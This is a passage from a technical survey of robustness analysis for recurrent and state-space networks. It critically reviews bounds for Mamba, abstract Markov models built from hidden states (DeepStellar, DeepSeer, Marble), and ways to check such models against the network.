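
To limit the drift, they use the way Mamba computes its decay. The decay is a = e^(−λΔ), where λ is a fixed rate and Δ is a timescale that the model calculates from the input. An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues measures the difference between the timescales of the two runs by subtraction. It grows in proportion to the length of the input unless Δ has a lower limit above zero. Humphries and Midgley measure the ratio of the timescales. If the ratio never exceeds e^ρ in either direction and the values of c never differ by more than η, two runs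 from the same starting state in [−M, M] are never further apart than

η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

With M = 1, equal values of c and timescales within 1% of each other, the bound is 0.02 for inputs of any length. It doesn't grow with length because a small Δ also gives the new input a small weight, 1 − a. Changing Δ by 1% changes a by at most 1% of that weight, so the error added at each step stays in proportion to the weight of the new input. For small changes, some pairs of runs drift about half as far apart as the bound allows, so no bound based on the same quantities can be much tighter.

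Humphries and Midgley then extended the bound to whole Mamba blocks and tested it on two small models trained on one day of market data. For inputs of 5,000 steps, a bound built on the earlier analysis was about 540 times larger than theirs in a model with a restricted timescale, and about 20,000 times larger in a model with Mamba's usual timescale. In the first model, that bound was tighter than theirs only up to about step 8.

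Their own bound is still far too loose to use as a robustness certificate, at between 306,000 and 3.2 million times the largest effect that gradient attacks found. In one block, the bound allows an input change of one millionth to move the output by about 9, but no attack moved it by more than about 0.00003. Most of the gap arises because the bound covers every possible input. When they analysed changes of up to 0.0001 around a known input, the bound was at most 12.7 times the effect of the attacks. An analyst who knows which inputs matter should therefore start from them.

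The theorem requires the decay to be a real number between 0 and 1, so it does not apply to Mamba-3, a newer version of Mamba that updates its state with complex numbers. Disks do not solve this problem either, because their error is guaranteed to stay small only if the input cannot change how far the state rotates at each step, and in Mamba-3 the input can change this.

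## Building an abstract model from recorded hidden states

An analyst who needs only an estimate of robustness, not a certificate, can summarise the network's recorded hidden states in a small Markov chain. The chain's usefulness depends on how the analyst groups the states and how much data each group contains.

### The procedure in DeepStellar

In *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues build the chain as follows.

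1. Run the trained network on its training data and record the hidden state after every input element. This step is known as profiling.
2. Find the principal components of the recorded states and keep the first k. The first component is the direction in which the states vary most. The second is the direction, at right angles to the first, in which they vary most, and so on. Each hidden state is now a list of k numbers.
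3. On each component, take the lowest and highest recorded values and cut the range between them into m equal intervals. This divides the space into mᵏ cells.
4. Treat each cell that contains at least one recorded state as an abstract state.
5. Count the moves between cells and turn the counts into probabilities:

Pr(A → B) = (recorded moves from A to B) / (all recorded moves out of A)

Du and colleagues use the training data because it best reflects what the network has learned. The chain therefore describes how the network behaves on inputs like the training data, and may be less accurate for other inputs.

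The largest network in *DeepStellar* was DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an open speech recogniser from Mozilla with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, which Du and colleagues ran on 193,284 recordings. For *DeepCruiser*, they recorded roughly 44 million states from version 0.3.0, which has 2,048 numbers in its state. That is about 90 billion numbers, or 720 gigabytes. Three components per state would take up only about one gigabyte, but finding the components requires the full vectors, so for the speech recognisers in *DeepStellar* they computed the components from a random 20% of the states.

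### A chain from three short reviews

Suppose a classifier reads three reviews of three words each, and the analyst sets k = 2 and m = 2. The table uses invented values to show the two components of each hidden state and the cell that contains it.

| Review | Start | After word 1 | After word 2 | After word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good but slow | (−0.1, −0.6) A | (0.8, −0.2) B | (0.5, 0.6) D | (−0.3, 0.2) C |
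| slow but good | (−0.1, −0.6) A | (−0.5, −0.2) A | (−0.3, 0.4) C | (0.6, 0.1) D |
| dull and slow | (−0.1, −0.6) A | (−0.7, −0.4) A | (−0.6, −0.5) A | (−0.8, −0.1) A |

The first component runs from −0.8 to 0.8 and the second from −0.6 to 0.6, so both cuts fall at 0. Both components are negative in A, only the first is positive in B, only the second is positive in C, and both are positive in D.

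Six of the nine moves start in A. Four of them stay in A, one goes to B and one goes to C, which gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B and C each have one outgoing move, to D, and D has one outgoing move, to C. The chain gives each of these three moves a probability of 1, based on a single observation.

The chain also allows paths that no review took, such as A → C → D → C, which joins the end of the first review to the second. One review in three moves from the start to B, but the chain gives this move a probability of only 1/6, because A also contains the states after "slow", "dull" and "and", none of which led to B.

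With m = 4, the start has its own cell. The three reviews move from it to three different cells, so each of these moves correctly gets probability 1/3. However, the nine moves now form nine different transitions, and the analyst has seen each only once.

Another way to reduce the error is to include some history in the abstract state. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a framework for building abstract models of language models, lets a state in its grids cover up to three successive hidden states. This separates visits to the same cell by different routes, but it also increases the number of possible states, which leaves less data for each one.

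### How fine to make the grid

Du and colleagues tried 13 combinations of k and m on each of four networks. The table shows some of the resulting models of DeepSpeech 0.1.1.

| k | m | Cells in the grid | Abstract states | Transitions | Transitions per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 595 | 13,643 | 23 |
| 3 | 40 | 64,000 | 26,154 | 2,480,927 | 95 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 million | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | 39 |
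| 6 | 20 | 64 million | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 | 17 |
| 6 | 40 | 4.1 billion | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | 2.4 |

With three components, a finer grid raises the number of transitions per state because it distinguishes more destinations. With six, a finer grid lowers the number from 39 to 2.4, although the network itself is no more predictable. Because speech varies, even a small cell should lead to many others, but most cells probably contain too few recorded states to show this. In the finest model of an LSTM that reads handwritten digits, 194,765 states have 213,978 transitions, or 1.1 each, so the model is close to a list of the recorded traces.

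The number of observations behind each transition would show this directly. Du and colleagues don't report it, but a rough estimate is possible for DeepSpeech 0.3.0. *DeepCruiser* and *DeepStellar* both give 3,291 states for this network at k = 3 and m = 20, so they probably used the same recordings, with about 44 million moves. At k = 3 and m = 10, the model has 10,836 transitions, averaging about 4,000 observations each. At k = 6 and m = 40, it has 37.6 million transitions, averaging 1.2.

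A probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05 when estimated from 100 independent moves, and 0.25 when estimated from four. The real errors are probably larger, because successive slices of one recording resemble each other. The data is also spread unevenly across the abstract states, which averages don't show. At k = 6 and m = 10, 100 test recordings passed through only 14% of the abstract states of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, but those states accounted for 81% of visits during profiling.

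A grid that is too fine can make the model useless as well as unreliable. Du and colleagues altered recordings slightly and measured how many abstract states each altered recording shared with its original. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with k = 6, this overlap had a rank correlation of −0.54 with the difference between the two transcripts at m = 10, but only −0.06 at m = 40. At the finer setting, almost any alteration probably sends the trace through different cells, whether or not it changes the transcript.

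At k = 2 and m = 5 the grid has 25 cells, but the published model of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has 26 states, possibly because values exactly on the upper edge of the range got their own cell. The difference hardly matters for a large model, but anyone who reproduces the method has to decide how to handle such values.

### What principal components can discard

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the states vary along them, which can differ from how much the output depends on them. Suppose a hidden state has two unrelated numbers. The first varies between −1 and 1 with the loudness of the speaker. The second varies between −0.05 and 0.05, and its sign alone determines the output. If the two distributions have the same shape, the first component accounts for 99.75% of the variance, but a chain built from that component alone (k = 1) contains no information about the output.

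Trained networks can behave in much the same way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small feedforward network that classifies its inputs by two features, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network classified new inputs perfectly by both features, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. The top principal components grouped the states by the easy feature alone.

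*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the reverse experiment, which removed the top components and kept the rest. Predictions of the hard feature remained largely intact. With one easy feature in the task, the hard feature appeared on the third component, and each additional easy feature moved it one component later. An analyst who kept only the first three components would therefore miss the hard feature if the task had two or more easy features.

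These networks were not recurrent, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, so recurrent networks probably have them too. DeepStellar reduces each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to between two and six without reporting how much variance remains. Even a high figure would not show that the reduction keeps the information the network uses, as the loudness example shows.

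One remedy is to choose recordings in which the property of interest varies a lot. *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025), a method for flagging harmful requests to language models, does this with 640 safe and harmful texts. It reduces the resulting states to eight principal components and divides the states into 32 groups. Harmfulness probably accounts for much of the variance among such texts. But the safe and harmful texts come from different datasets, so the components can also reflect differences in topic or style.

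### Other ways of grouping states

Every grouping method assumes something about which states are alike. In DeepStellar's grid, the distance between two cells is the number of intervals between them, summed over the components. An interval counts the same on every component, even though the sixth may have a much narrower range than the first. The grid is also sensitive to outliers. If nearly all values on a component lie between −1 and 1 but one is 9, dividing the range into ten equal intervals makes each one unit wide, and nearly every state falls into the first two.

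K-means groups states around centres instead of using fixed intervals. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres. It then assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats these two steps. Because it uses straight-line distance, components with a wide range dominate the grouping, and it may cut a long, thin cluster into pieces. Du and colleagues rejected k-means because they doubted that it would scale to the state spaces of real speech and language systems, and a grid takes less computation.

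A Gaussian mixture treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre, width and orientation, so distance can be measured differently in each group. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a tool for inspecting and debugging recurrent networks, replaced DeepStellar's grid with such a mixture because new hidden states can fall outside the grid and the number of cells grows as mᵏ. It kept 20 components and used 40 groups.

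Wang and colleagues then checked how often the abstract model and the network made the same prediction on test data. The two agreed on 99.88% of comments in a toxicity task, 97.04% of questions in a task about insincere questions, and 85.59% of articles in a task with four news topics. The toxicity result is less impressive because about 92% of the training comments were harmless, so a model that labelled every comment harmless would probably agree with the network about 90% of the time. On the news articles, agreement was only slightly higher on the training data (86.28%), so new data does not explain most of the disagreement. Adding more than 40 groups made little difference, so having too few groups does not explain most of it either.

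A mixture always assigns a new state to one of its groups, however far it is from the recorded states. This is convenient for drawing a diagram, which was Wang and colleagues' purpose, but it can be a disadvantage for testing, because a state outside the grid is a useful warning that the network is doing something new.

Song and colleagues compared all three methods on language models, using 180 settings. K-means and Gaussian mixtures usually gave more compact models and left fewer test states and transitions unmatched, while grids produced many empty cells. Grids did better on a measure of whether transitions balance predictability and randomness. But the grids used 3, 5 or 10 principal components and the other two methods used 512, 1,024 or 2,048, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grouping method. Within each method, keeping more components usually left fewer test states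 and transitions unmatched, but small changes in the hidden state then changed its group more often.

All three methods group states by where they lie, without regard to what the network does next. The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* instead starts with all states in a single group. When a hidden state needs to be separated from others in its group, the method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible, to draw a curved boundary between them. Each split adds one group and leaves the rest of the space unchanged. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that a split is necessary when a single group corresponds to two different states of the machine that the method is learning.

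Splitting groups selectively assumes only that states close to a separated state belong with it, and it adds detail where the network's behaviour requires it. It also needs a way to detect conflicts, which means querying the network as well as recording its hidden states. Du and colleagues also split groups selectively in *Marble*.

An analyst can also keep the groups coarse and build a better model from them. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) clusters the hidden states and then learns a probabilistic automaton from the sequences of clusters, instead of treating each cluster as one state. On average, its automata gave the same output as the networks on 94.29% of inputs.

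### Adding the input

To avoid averaging over the inputs, *DeepCruiser* uses an MDP, which counts the moves separately for each group x of similar inputs:

Pr(A → B given x) = (moves from A to B on inputs in x) / (all moves out of A on inputs in x)

If each word in the three short reviews forms its own group, "good" leads from A to B, "but" leads from A to C, and the other three words leave the state in A, each with probability 1. The chain gave these moves probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 only because it pooled the words.

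Separate counts also transfer better to texts with a different mix of words. In the earlier table, 40 of the 100 moves out of N, the negative group, followed words of praise, and the chain gave the move to P a probability of 0.4. If only 10% of the words in new reviews express praise, the MDP gives this move a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.15, while the chain still gives 0.4.

However, the same data then has to cover many more cases. The three reviews have four abstract states and five different words, which makes 20 pairs. The nine moves cover only eight of them, and only one pair, "slow" in A, occurs more than once. The model has no data on what happens when the network reads "dull" in D. For the 595 states of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, ten groups of inputs would mean up to 5,950 sets of probabilities. Each would have a tenth of the observations on average, so the standard errors would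 be about three times as large.

For language models, Wei and colleagues consider separate transitions for every token infeasible, and ReGA uses a chain that doesn't distinguish between tokens. Even with ReGA's 32 states, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would produce more than a million state-token pairs. Grouping the tokens reduces this number, but the analyst then has to decide which tokens are alike.

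### What to report about an abstract model

Readers can judge such a model only if they know how the analyst grouped the hidden states and what data the analyst used. The table lists what a report should include, along with what Du and colleagues give for one of their models, DeepSpeech 0.1.1 at k = 3 and m = 10. The median number of observations per transition is more informative than the mean, because a few very common transitions can raise the mean. If the model includes inputs, the report should also explain how the analyst grouped them and give the number of observations for each pair of state and input group.

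| What to state | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 in DeepStellar |
|---|---|
| Inputs used for profiling | 193,284 training recordings |
| Number of recorded states and moves | Not given |
| Data used to find the components | A random 20% of the recorded states |
| k and m, or the grouping method and number of groups | k = 3, m = 10 |
| Share of the variance kept | Not given |
| Number of abstract states | 595, in a grid of 1,000 cells |
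| Number of transitions | 13,643 |
| Median observations per transition, and share seen only once | Not given |
| Treatment of new states outside the recorded range | Further cells beyond the edge of the grid |

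## Estimating robustness from a Markov decision process

An MDP gives the probability of each move between abstract states, but it doesn't show how a changed word would affect the output. In *Marble*, Du and colleagues add this information by labeling each pair of abstract state and input group with the outputs that the network gives when the next word changes at random. They assume that the network will be about equally sensitive to a change in the next word after any two texts that leave it in similar hidden states. An analyst can then measure this sensitivity once, on the training texts, and look it up for new ones. They have live systems in mind, which could switch to a backup when the estimated robustness is low.

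### Building the labelled model

The method has six steps.

1. Sort the words into groups of synonyms. Du and colleagues obtained 3,572 groups from their cosine threshold of 0.75. When a word changes, every member of its group, including the word itself, is equally likely to take its place.
2. Run the network on the training texts and record every hidden state, word and output.
3. Return to each recorded step. From the same hidden state s, give the network N replacements for the word x, drawn at random from its group, and count the outputs. The share of draws that produce each output is the distribution γ(s, x).
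4. Reduce the hidden states to a few principal components (16, 32 or 64 in the experiments) and sort them into abstract states.
5. For each abstract state A and input group X, compute the label η(A, X), which is the average of γ(s, x) over all recorded pairs with s in A and x in X.
6. Count the moves between abstract states separately for each input group, as Du and colleagues had already done in *DeepCruiser*.

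To estimate the robustness of a word in a new text, the analyst runs the network on the text once and finds the network's abstract state just before the word. The estimate is the probability that the label assigns to the network's actual output.

The similarity requirement in step 1 doesn't fully determine the groups. All members of a group have to be similar to one another, but two words can each have a cosine similarity of 0.75 to a third word and only 0.125 to each other. The third word then can't share a group with both. Du and colleagues don't explain how they decide such cases, although the decision determines which replacements the third word can have.

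The outputs may need grouping too. In a classifier, each class can be its own group, but for a network that predicts a steering angle, Du and colleagues suggest dividing the angles into ranges. A replacement then counts as harmful only if it moves the angle into another range.

### A label calculated by hand

The published example uses three film reviews: "I really like this movie", "I like this movie" and "We like this movie". The three hidden states just before "this" fall into the same abstract state. "This" may become "the" or "that" or stay the same, each with probability 1/3. The network outputs 1 (positive) for the original word in all three reviews.

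| Words read so far | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 | True robustness | Estimate from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I really like | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| I like | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| We like | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |

The label is the average of the three distributions:

η = ((1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3, (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3) = (4/9, 5/9)

After "We like", replacing "this" with either "the" or "that" turns the output negative, so the true robustness of "this" is 1/3. The model's estimate is 5/9, the same as for the other two reviews. An analyst who relied on this estimate would conclude that the output stays the same more often than it changes, and would have no reason to examine this review before the others.

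Averaging can make the estimate wrong even when no replacement changes the output. Suppose an abstract state contains two hidden states, one from which the network always outputs 0 and one from which it always outputs 1, whichever synonym comes next. Both have a true robustness of 1. The label is (1/2, 1/2), so the model estimates the robustness of each as 1/2. A low estimate may therefore mean that the word is fragile or that the abstract state combines hidden states with different outputs.

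### More than one step ahead

To estimate robustness k steps after position i, Du and colleagues sum over paths through the MDP:

Γₖ(x, i) = Σ ρ(π) η(A_π, Xᵢ₊ₖ)[y]

Each path π starts in the abstract state before xᵢ and makes k moves, using the input groups of the words xᵢ through xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁. ρ(π) is the product of the transition probabilities along the path, A_π is the abstract state where the path ends, and Xᵢ₊ₖ is the input group of the word at position i + k. The last factor is the probability that the label for A_π and Xᵢ₊ₖ assigns to y, the network's original output at position i + k. When k = 0, the path has no moves, and the formula returns the label used in the table.

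In the example, a word from the group "the, that, this" leads to one abstract state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. In both, the next word, "movie", has no synonyms and the output is always 1. The robustness of "this" at k = 1 is therefore

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1

According to this estimate, changing "this" never affects the output after "movie". But nobody ran the network on "We like the movie". Step 3 stops one word after each replacement, and the transitions in step 6 come only from the original texts, all of which contain "this". If the output stays negative after "movie", the estimate of 1 is wrong. A larger training set would reduce the problem because it would contain many texts with "the" and "that". The estimate would still weight words by how often they occur in the training texts, though, rather than by the mutation function.

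The formula also measures the effect of changing the wrong word. The labels describe what happens when the word at the end of the path changes, whereas k-step pointwise robustness, as defined earlier, considers changes only to the word at position i. The formula therefore matches the definition only at k = 0. Suppose the word at position i has no synonyms, so its true robustness is 1 for every k. If half of the allowed replacements for the word k steps later alter the output, the formula gives 1/2.

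An analyst could repair both faults, but the model would have to include the states the network reaches after each replacement and a second set of labels that record the outputs for unchanged words. The path sum would then end with a label from this second set. The experiments in *Marble* cover only the 0-step case, so they don't show how either version performs.

### Splitting an abstract state

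The quality of the labels depends on which hidden states share an abstract state. Du and colleagues begin with all hidden states in a single abstract state and split it where the labels are too inaccurate. For each pair of abstract state and input group, they compute the mean squared distance between the recorded distributions and the label. In the example, the distributions (1/3, 2/3) each lie at a squared distance of 2/81 from (4/9, 5/9), and (2/3, 1/3) lies at 8/81:

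error = (2/81 + 2/81 + 8/81)/3 = 4/81

The threshold in the example is 1/27, or 3/81. The error exceeds this threshold, so the abstract state has to be split, which takes three steps.

1. K-means sorts the three distributions into two clusters. The two copies of (1/3, 2/3) form one, and (2/3, 1/3) forms the other.
2. A support vector classifier learns to predict the cluster from the hidden state. It draws a boundary with the states after "I really like" and "I like" on one side and the state after "We like" on the other.
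3. Each side becomes an abstract state, and the algorithm recomputes all transitions and labels.

The new labels are (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), and the estimates for all three reviews are now correct. The algorithm repeats the process until every pair is within the threshold.

The classifier is necessary because k-means groups distributions, and the analyst has no distribution for a new hidden state without testing replacements there. The classifier uses the state's position instead. If fragile and robust states lie close together, no simple boundary separates them, and the new groups will still be mixed.

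Du and colleagues prove that a split never increases the total error on the recorded data. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so giving each half its own average can't make the fit worse. This is true of any split, so it doesn't justify splitting in this particular way. They also argue that the algorithm must stop, because there are finitely many recorded states and every round adds an abstract state. This argument holds only if the classifier puts at least one recorded state on each side of the split. If one cluster is tiny, the classifier may put every state on the same side, so an implementation should check for this.

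Each split applies to every word, not only the one that caused it. When "this" causes an abstract state to split, the recorded observations of "movie" in that state split too, even if they were perfectly consistent. After many splits, few observations remain for each pair of abstract state and word. A pair with only one observation has an error of zero because its label is that observation, so the algorithm can meet its threshold by memorising the training data.

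### Model size and accuracy

Du and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on each of three datasets. The first, QC, contains short texts averaging 9.2 words. They describe these as news titles, although the work they cite for the dataset is about classifying questions. The second contains toxic and harmless comments averaging 54.8 words, and the third contains the film reviews described earlier. The networks correctly classified about 83%, 93% and 91% of the test texts in the three datasets, respectively.

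For comparison, they built a second set of models by dividing the hidden states at random and fitting the same kind of classifier to the result. The table gives averages for the LSTMs over three thresholds. A missed transition is one that the network makes on new texts but the model does not contain.

| | QC | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract states, Marble | 823 | 2,211 | 8,460 |
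| Abstract states, random splitting | 2,264 | 9,267 | 48,021 |
| Missed transitions, Marble | 39.9% | 11.1% | 21.3% |
| Missed transitions, random splitting | 54.2% | 20.2% | 45.2% |
| Refinement time, Marble | 88 s | 917 s | 2,421 s |
| Refinement time, random splitting | 53 s | 686 s | 810 s |

Smaller models tend to miss fewer transitions because they distinguish fewer of them, so it's fairer to compare models of similar size. For QC, Marble's largest model has 1,158 abstract states, misses 45% of transitions and has a mean squared error of 0.04 on new texts. The smallest random model has 1,228 states, misses 50% and has an error of 0.09. For film reviews, Marble's largest model has 13,494 states and an error of 0.02, while the smallest random model has 23,510 states and an error of 0.08. Splitting by robustness is clearly better than splitting at random, but random splitting is a low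 standard. An ordinary clustering of the hidden states would have been a harder test.

The models are also sparse. The QC training set has 20,000 texts, which produce about 184,000 moves, and Marble's models of it average 125,000 transitions, so there are at most 1.5 observations per transition. The figure is about 3.0 for toxic comments and 1.7 for film reviews. Many of the transition probabilities must therefore come from a single observation.

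A missing next move doesn't affect the 0-step estimate, which uses only the label for the current state and word, as long as that label exists. Du and colleagues count missing moves but not missing labels, and they don't explain what the method returns when there is no label. A k-step estimate also needs the moves. If 21.3% of moves were missing independently of one another, the model would contain all of ten successive moves only about 9% of the time.

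An error of 0.03, the figure for film reviews at the two looser thresholds, corresponds to a typical error of 0.12 in a probability. Whether that is good depends on how much robustness varies from word to word. Suppose an estimator assumed that no replacement changes the output. For a two-class network, its squared error on a word would be 2q², which is at most 2q, where q is the probability that a replacement changes the output. When Du and colleagues replaced random words in film reviews, 1.7% of the verdicts changed. If immediate outputs changed as rarely, this estimator's error would be at most 0.034, close to Marble's. Immediate outputs may well change more often than verdicts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

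The model before the first split would make an even better baseline. It has a single abstract state, so it stores one average distribution for each group of synonyms, regardless of the preceding words. The algorithm computes this model in every run, but Du and colleagues don't report its accuracy. Without that figure, we can't tell how much the hidden state contributes to the estimates and how much comes from knowing which words are sensitive in general.

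### Thresholds too high to cause a split

Du and colleagues give the thresholds in their experiments as 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. These can't be on the same scale as the 1/27 in the worked example.

If b stands for a recorded distribution and m for the average of all of them, the mean squared distance from the average is

mean of ‖b‖² − ‖m‖²

Because b is a list of probabilities, ‖b‖² is at most 1. With C classes, ‖m‖² is at least 1/C, which it equals when the average gives every class the same probability. The error therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/C. The toxic comments and the film reviews have two classes, so their limit is 0.5. An abstract state reaches this limit when half of its hidden states always give one output and half always give the other.

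A threshold of 0.6 could therefore never cause a split in these networks, and a threshold of 1.0 could never cause one in any network. Yet at a threshold of 1.0, the refinement ran for 23 rounds on toxic comments and produced 973 abstract states. On film reviews it ran for 26 rounds and produced 3,541.

Du and colleagues don't explain the threshold's scale. They may have compared the threshold with the sum of the squared distances instead of the mean, or given it as a percentage. If the threshold is 1.0 and applies to the sum, a word with 1,000 observations in an abstract state causes a split as soon as its mean error passes 0.001, while a word with two observations can never cause a split in a two-class network. If it is a percentage, the limit on the mean error is 0.01 for every word. The two readings lead to different models, so anyone reproducing the models will have to find out from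 the code which scale applies.

The description of the experiments also omits N, the number of replacements per step. N affects the refinement because the recorded distributions contain sampling noise. If the true probabilities are (1/2, 1/2) and N is 20, noise alone adds an average of 0.025 to the squared distance. With a limit of 0.01, that would be enough to split equally robust states.

### Speed

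Du and colleagues compared Marble with POPQORN, which uses bound propagation to certify a radius around each word. Marble took an average of 0.03 seconds to estimate the robustness of every word in a QC text, and POPQORN took 52.8 minutes, about 100,000 times as long. On the larger networks for toxic comments and film reviews, Marble took 0.24 seconds per comment and 1.07 seconds per review, while POPQORN could not finish. POPQORN's published code also did not support GRUs.

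POPQORN takes longer but gives a guarantee, whereas a Marble estimate of 1 means only that no sampled replacement changed the output at the recorded states in the group. Another state in the same group may behave differently. For text, POPQORN's guarantee may not cover any other word, as described earlier. The 52.8 minutes is also the time for only one tool, from 2019, which uses a slow search to find its planes.

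Marble's times leave out the time spent building the model, but this hardly affects the comparison with POPQORN. Refinement for QC took about 88 seconds, or about 0.01 seconds for each of the 8,000 test texts. The sampling in step 3 adds to this, and the analyst has to repeat the whole process whenever the network changes.

A comparison with direct calculation would have been more useful. Du and colleagues argue that sampling replacements for each new text is too slow for live use, but they don't time it. In the 0-step case it should be fast. Running the network once on a review gives all the hidden states, and testing each replacement then takes one more step from a known state. For the 256-word review in the earlier example, this means 1,280 steps, which can all run in parallel. If the word vectors have 300 numbers, an LSTM with 300 units has about 720,000 weights, so the total is about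 0.9 billion multiplications. A processor that performs 50 billion a second, a modest rate for a desktop computer, would need about 0.02 seconds, whereas Marble takes 1.07 seconds to approximate the same result.

Following every replacement to the end of the review takes about 128 times as many steps, or about 2.4 seconds on the same processor, but it gives the exact effect of each replacement on the verdict. When the lists of synonyms are short, an analyst who wants to measure robustness on a particular text therefore has little reason to use an abstract model.

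An MDP is easier to justify when nobody can list the possible replacements, as with speech or sensor readings, and each estimate needs many samples. Du and colleagues designed the method to cover such inputs but leave speech and images to future work. A labelled MDP also summarises where a network is fragile in its state space, which calculations for individual texts don't show.

### Attacking the words with the lowest estimates

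Du and colleagues tested the estimates by using them to choose which words to attack. In each text, they swapped the word with the lowest estimated robustness for a random synonym, and counted how often the classification changed. They did the same for the word with the highest estimate and for a word chosen at random, and repeated everything 100 times. The table shows the percentage of attacks on the LSTMs that succeeded, averaged over six settings for Marble.

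| Word replaced | QC | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least robust according to Marble | 20.1 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Least robust according to POPQORN | 14.9 | Not run | Not run |
| Random word | 11.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Most robust according to POPQORN | 10.0 | Not run | Not run |
| Most robust according to Marble | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Marble's estimates are informative in all three datasets. On toxic comments, attacks on the word it rates least robust succeed about three times as often as attacks on a random word. The labels describe only the output immediately after the changed word, while an attack succeeds if the classification of the whole text changes. Short-term sensitivity therefore seems to help predict whether the final classification will change.

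The comparison with POPQORN is much weaker evidence. POPQORN finished only 42 of the QC texts within a 12-hour limit, so the QC figures for all methods come from those 42. At 52.8 minutes each, running them one after another would have taken 37 hours, so the limit probably applied to each text or several texts ran at once. If it applied to each text, those that finished are probably shorter than most. One text is 2.4% of the sample, so Marble's advantage of 5.2 percentage points amounts to about two texts. The 100 repetitions average out the random choice of synonyms but don't add texts. Du and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but warn that the comparison with POPQORN may not be, because the sample is so small.

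The test also favours Marble. Du and colleagues built Marble's labels from replacements within their synonym groups and then attacked with replacements from the same groups, while POPQORN received no information about synonyms. POPQORN could therefore select a word that has a small certified radius but no synonyms to replace it with. Du and colleagues don't mention whether they excluded such words. A fairer test would use replacements from another source, such as the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, or restrict POPQORN's ranking to words that have synonyms.

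A more accurate model doesn't always give better targets for attack. On toxic comments, with 16 principal components, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the model from 3,577 abstract states to 973, and attacks on the least robust word succeeded 10.2% of the time instead of 7.3%. The same thing happened with 32 components. The smaller models missed fewer transitions, and their labels averaged over more observations, which may explain the improvement. Film reviews didn't show this pattern. An analyst who wants to find fragile words should therefore choose the threshold by testing attacks on separate texts rather than by minimising label error.

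Du and colleagues judged the estimates by attacks because, they argue, no true values of robustness exist for comparison. But an analyst can compute the true values for synonym replacements by trying every one, which takes 45 runs of the network for a QC text of nine words with five synonyms each. This would show directly how well Marble ranks the words and how often an attack on the truly weakest word succeeds. Without that success rate as an upper limit, it's unclear whether 20.1% is close to the best possible result.

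### Related and later work

Du's doctoral thesis, *Towards secure and robust stateful deep learning systems with model-based analysis* (2020), describes an earlier version of the method and tests it on one LSTM and one GRU with two text datasets. Du also proposes using the estimates in a running system, where a monitor counts how often the network passes through states with low robustness while it reads an input, and raises an alarm if this happens too often. Du developed a formal language for such rules, in which an analyst can limit how many times an event may occur within a given period. For a broad class of these rules, the resources needed for monitoring do not grow with the length of the input. Du tested the language on Android malware and abnormal traffic in autonomous vehicles, so the results don't show how well robustness alarms work for recurrent networks.

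*DeepCover* (2024), which has a similar aim to Marble, groups the hidden states of simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with k-means, derives a state machine from the groups, and trains a tree-based model on features of these states to predict when the network will make a mistake. Predicting mistakes is different from estimating robustness, as Marble does, because a network can be wrong about a text and still give the same wrong answer after every allowed replacement. But DeepCover's predictor is easier to check, because the analyst needs only texts with known correct answers and doesn't have to choose a set of replacements.

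## Checking the abstract model against the network

An abstract model built from traces is not enough by itself to prove anything about other inputs, because a new input can put the network into a state that appears in none of the traces.

The people counter described earlier, which stops counting at five, is an extreme case. Suppose an analyst records it on days when the room never holds more than five people, and treats each value of its count as an abstract state. The model then has six states, 0 to 5, and every arrival or departure moves it up or down by one. In this model, "empty" always means that nobody is inside. The fault is in the one move missing from the recordings, from state 5 back to state 5 when a sixth person arrives.

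Merging hidden states that are close but not identical can cause further errors. In the earlier tanh network, the states 0.01 and −0.01 end up at +0.995 and −0.995 with no further input. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that if two sequences lead to exactly the same hidden vector, any further input will produce the same outputs after both, so merging them loses nothing.

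An analyst can look for both kinds of error with four checks, starting with the cheapest.

### Missed transitions on new inputs

The analyst runs the network on inputs that weren't used to build the model and counts the moves missing from the model. This count is zero on the profiling data, because the model was built from those moves. On new texts, Marble's abstract models of LSTMs missed between 11% and 40% of moves on average, depending on the dataset.

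A tester can estimate from the recorded counts, before running new inputs, how often the model will lack a transition. The chance that the next move is new is roughly the share of recorded moves whose transition occurred only once, an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. In the chain built earlier from three short reviews, this share is five out of nine. With the finer grid it is nine out of nine, so almost every new move would be missing from the chain. The estimate assumes that new inputs resemble the recorded ones.

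Altered inputs need a separate count of missed moves, because a robustness analysis is about how the network handles those inputs. If the model misses 5% of moves on ordinary reviews but 20% after synonym swaps, it is less complete on the inputs the analysis is meant to test.

A low count is necessary but not sufficient. A model with a single abstract state never misses a move, and it is useless.

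### Agreement of predictions

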